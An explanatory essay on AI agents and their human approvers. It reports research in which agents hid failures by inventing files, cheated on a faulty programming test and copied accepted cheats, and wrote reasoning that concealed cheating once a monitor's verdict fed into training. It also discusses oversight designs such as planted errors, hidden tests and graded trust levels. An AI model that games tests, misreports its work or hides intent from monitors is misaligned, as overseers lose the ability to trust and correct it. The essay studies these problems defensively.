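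When developers treat approval as success, an agent can learn to describe its errors in ways that hide them, even if nobody intends this. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people with limited time that wrong answers were right, but no better at the tasks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this concern to approvals. They argue that a tired approver may accept any fluent rationale, so an agent that learns from those approvals may produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The approver then has even less reason to look closely.

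Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a possibility and don't measure it in a deployed agent. They cite evidence for parts of it, including research in which agents under constraints concealed failures by inventing files or substituting other sources for unavailable ones.

Replacing a tired human approver with an automated checker doesn't stop the measurement from changing behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues on reward hacking, or earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A monitor could detect this by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. A company can avoid this by keeping some checks out of training and using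 them only to measure.

### How one approved error can lead to others

Vaid's experiments show that an approved error can change other agents' behaviour without any training. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests. An agent could honestly submit code that failed or report that the task was impossible, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the expected wrong answer.

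When OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put it in teams that shared a file of earlier submissions, each automatically labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because teams may have cheated more on problems where cheating was easier. A later experiment planted the submissions and varied how many were accepted cheats. Cheating rose from 44% with no accepted cheats to 96% with one. The 44% was so high partly because agents also read in the file that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that read that sentence, with no cheat to copy, cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

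Adding a note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. When Vaid replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still copied it. Even when the cheat was labelled as rejected, it showed them a method that worked. A caught error can therefore still do damage if other agents can read it.

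Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. The gap was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%). All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so it isn't clear how often an approved deletion would lead to more deletions.

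If approved errors lead to more bad proposals, even a count of all bad proposals depends partly on the approver. Suppose an agent makes 50 bad proposals a month, plus one more for every two errors approved the month before. If the approver catches 60% of bad proposals, the agent settles at 62.5 a month, of which 25 get through. If the approver catches 20%, it settles at about 83, of which about 67 get through. A company comparing two models would need to give both the same history, or start both with none.

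Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents issue warnings before then. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted in the record.

### Do agents wear down the people who check them?

So far the catch rate has fallen because the company cut review time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it would fall even if review time stayed the same, because supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in a 1983 paper on the "irony of automation" that operators of an automated system get little practice and lose track of what it is doing, but must take over when something unusual happens.

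The person approving an agent's actions has a harder job in some ways. They are usually also the user, so they want the task finished while they are supposed to look for reasons to stop it. The agent carries out its plan faster than they can read it. As the agent does more of the work, they also get less practice at the skills needed to recognise a mistake, which Mitchell and colleagues sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

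The evidence is stronger for lost attention than for lost skill. In Anthropic's study with planted commands, testers' catch rate dropped sharply within a single session, too quickly for them to have forgotten how to read a command. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early findings such as weaker brain connectivity among people who write essays with a language model. They cite no study that measured the same approvers' catch rates over months. The distinction matters in practice because a break may restore attention but won't restore a skill.

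They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while its plan is still changing. They add that agents are improving faster than people can get used to them, but this could weaken their argument, since a better agent may also need less checking.

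The best reply to their argument is that people may be replacing approvals with better forms of oversight. Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve more often but also interrupt more often. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work, and 50.5% said they set limits in advance. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that works without approvals, but within tested limits and with a safe way to stop, may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person.

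Suppose an approver spends nine seconds on each of 1,000 proposals and catches 15 of the 50 bad ones. The company then lets 900 routine actions run without approval, which leaves 90 seconds for each of the other 100. If those 100 include 40 of the bad proposals and the approver now catches 70% of them, 22 bad proposals get through instead of 35. If they include only 15, 39 or 40 get through, so the change is sensible only if the company knows how the bad proposals are split between the two groups.

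A company that counted refusals as agent errors would misjudge even the successful version. The approver would catch 28 errors instead of 15, so the agent's error rate would seem to rise from 1.5% to 2.8%, and the company might reverse a change that had prevented harm.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need judgement and letting them review related actions in batches, rather than having them approve everything. They differ from the defenders of monitoring mainly over whether someone who mostly watches will stay alert enough to step in. In the same survey, 40.2% of practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring, so turning off approvals doesn't always mean people watch more closely. Planting errors under both approval and monitoring would show which catches more.

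### Breaking the loop

The simplest protection is for the company to require evidence that doesn't depend on the approver's attention before it reduces checks. In month 2 of the simulation, the approver refuses 22.5 proposals and the recorded rate is 2.25%. If the company had also planted 40 bad proposals and the approver had caught 18, it could estimate that the approver catches 45% of bad proposals and that the agent made about 50. Allowing for the small number of tests, the true figure would probably be at least 37, or 3.7%, which is above the limit, so the company would stop reducing checks.

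Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed tests to decide when an approver needs a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that monitoring approvers is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to score well on the measure without checking better. Using the tests to set workloads, but not to decide pay or discipline, should reduce both problems.

If approvers accept nearly everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would place the deployment in the tier for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help when unsure. A long run of quick approvals, usually read as a point in the agent's favour, then counts as a warning about the supervision. Very good agents also produce long runs of approvals, so evaluators also need to plant errors to distinguish good work from reflexive approval.

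*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) proposes a system that continues to collect evidence after approvals end. It gives an agent one of four levels of trust for each skill. The agent first drafts actions without carrying them out, then acts with approval, then acts alone while a person checks a sample, and finally acts freely, with audits afterwards. Because each skill has its own level, a sales agent might assess customers freely but only draft contract terms. Only a person can raise a level, but a fixed program can lower it after a serious failure. No agent can edit its own level.

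The third level is especially useful for measurement because the person checks a sample of actions, so the agent can't avoid scrutiny by asking less often. But if 5% of the agent's actions were bad, a monthly sample of 100 would contain only about five bad ones, and a checker who caught 60% of them would find about three. The company would need several months of samples, or a more careful checker, to tell a 5% error rate from a 3% one.

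Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate approvers from the people who benefit when the work goes ahead, and to remove targets that reward sheer output. A manager whose bonus depends on how much the agent completes shouldn't decide that the agent's work no longer needs approval.
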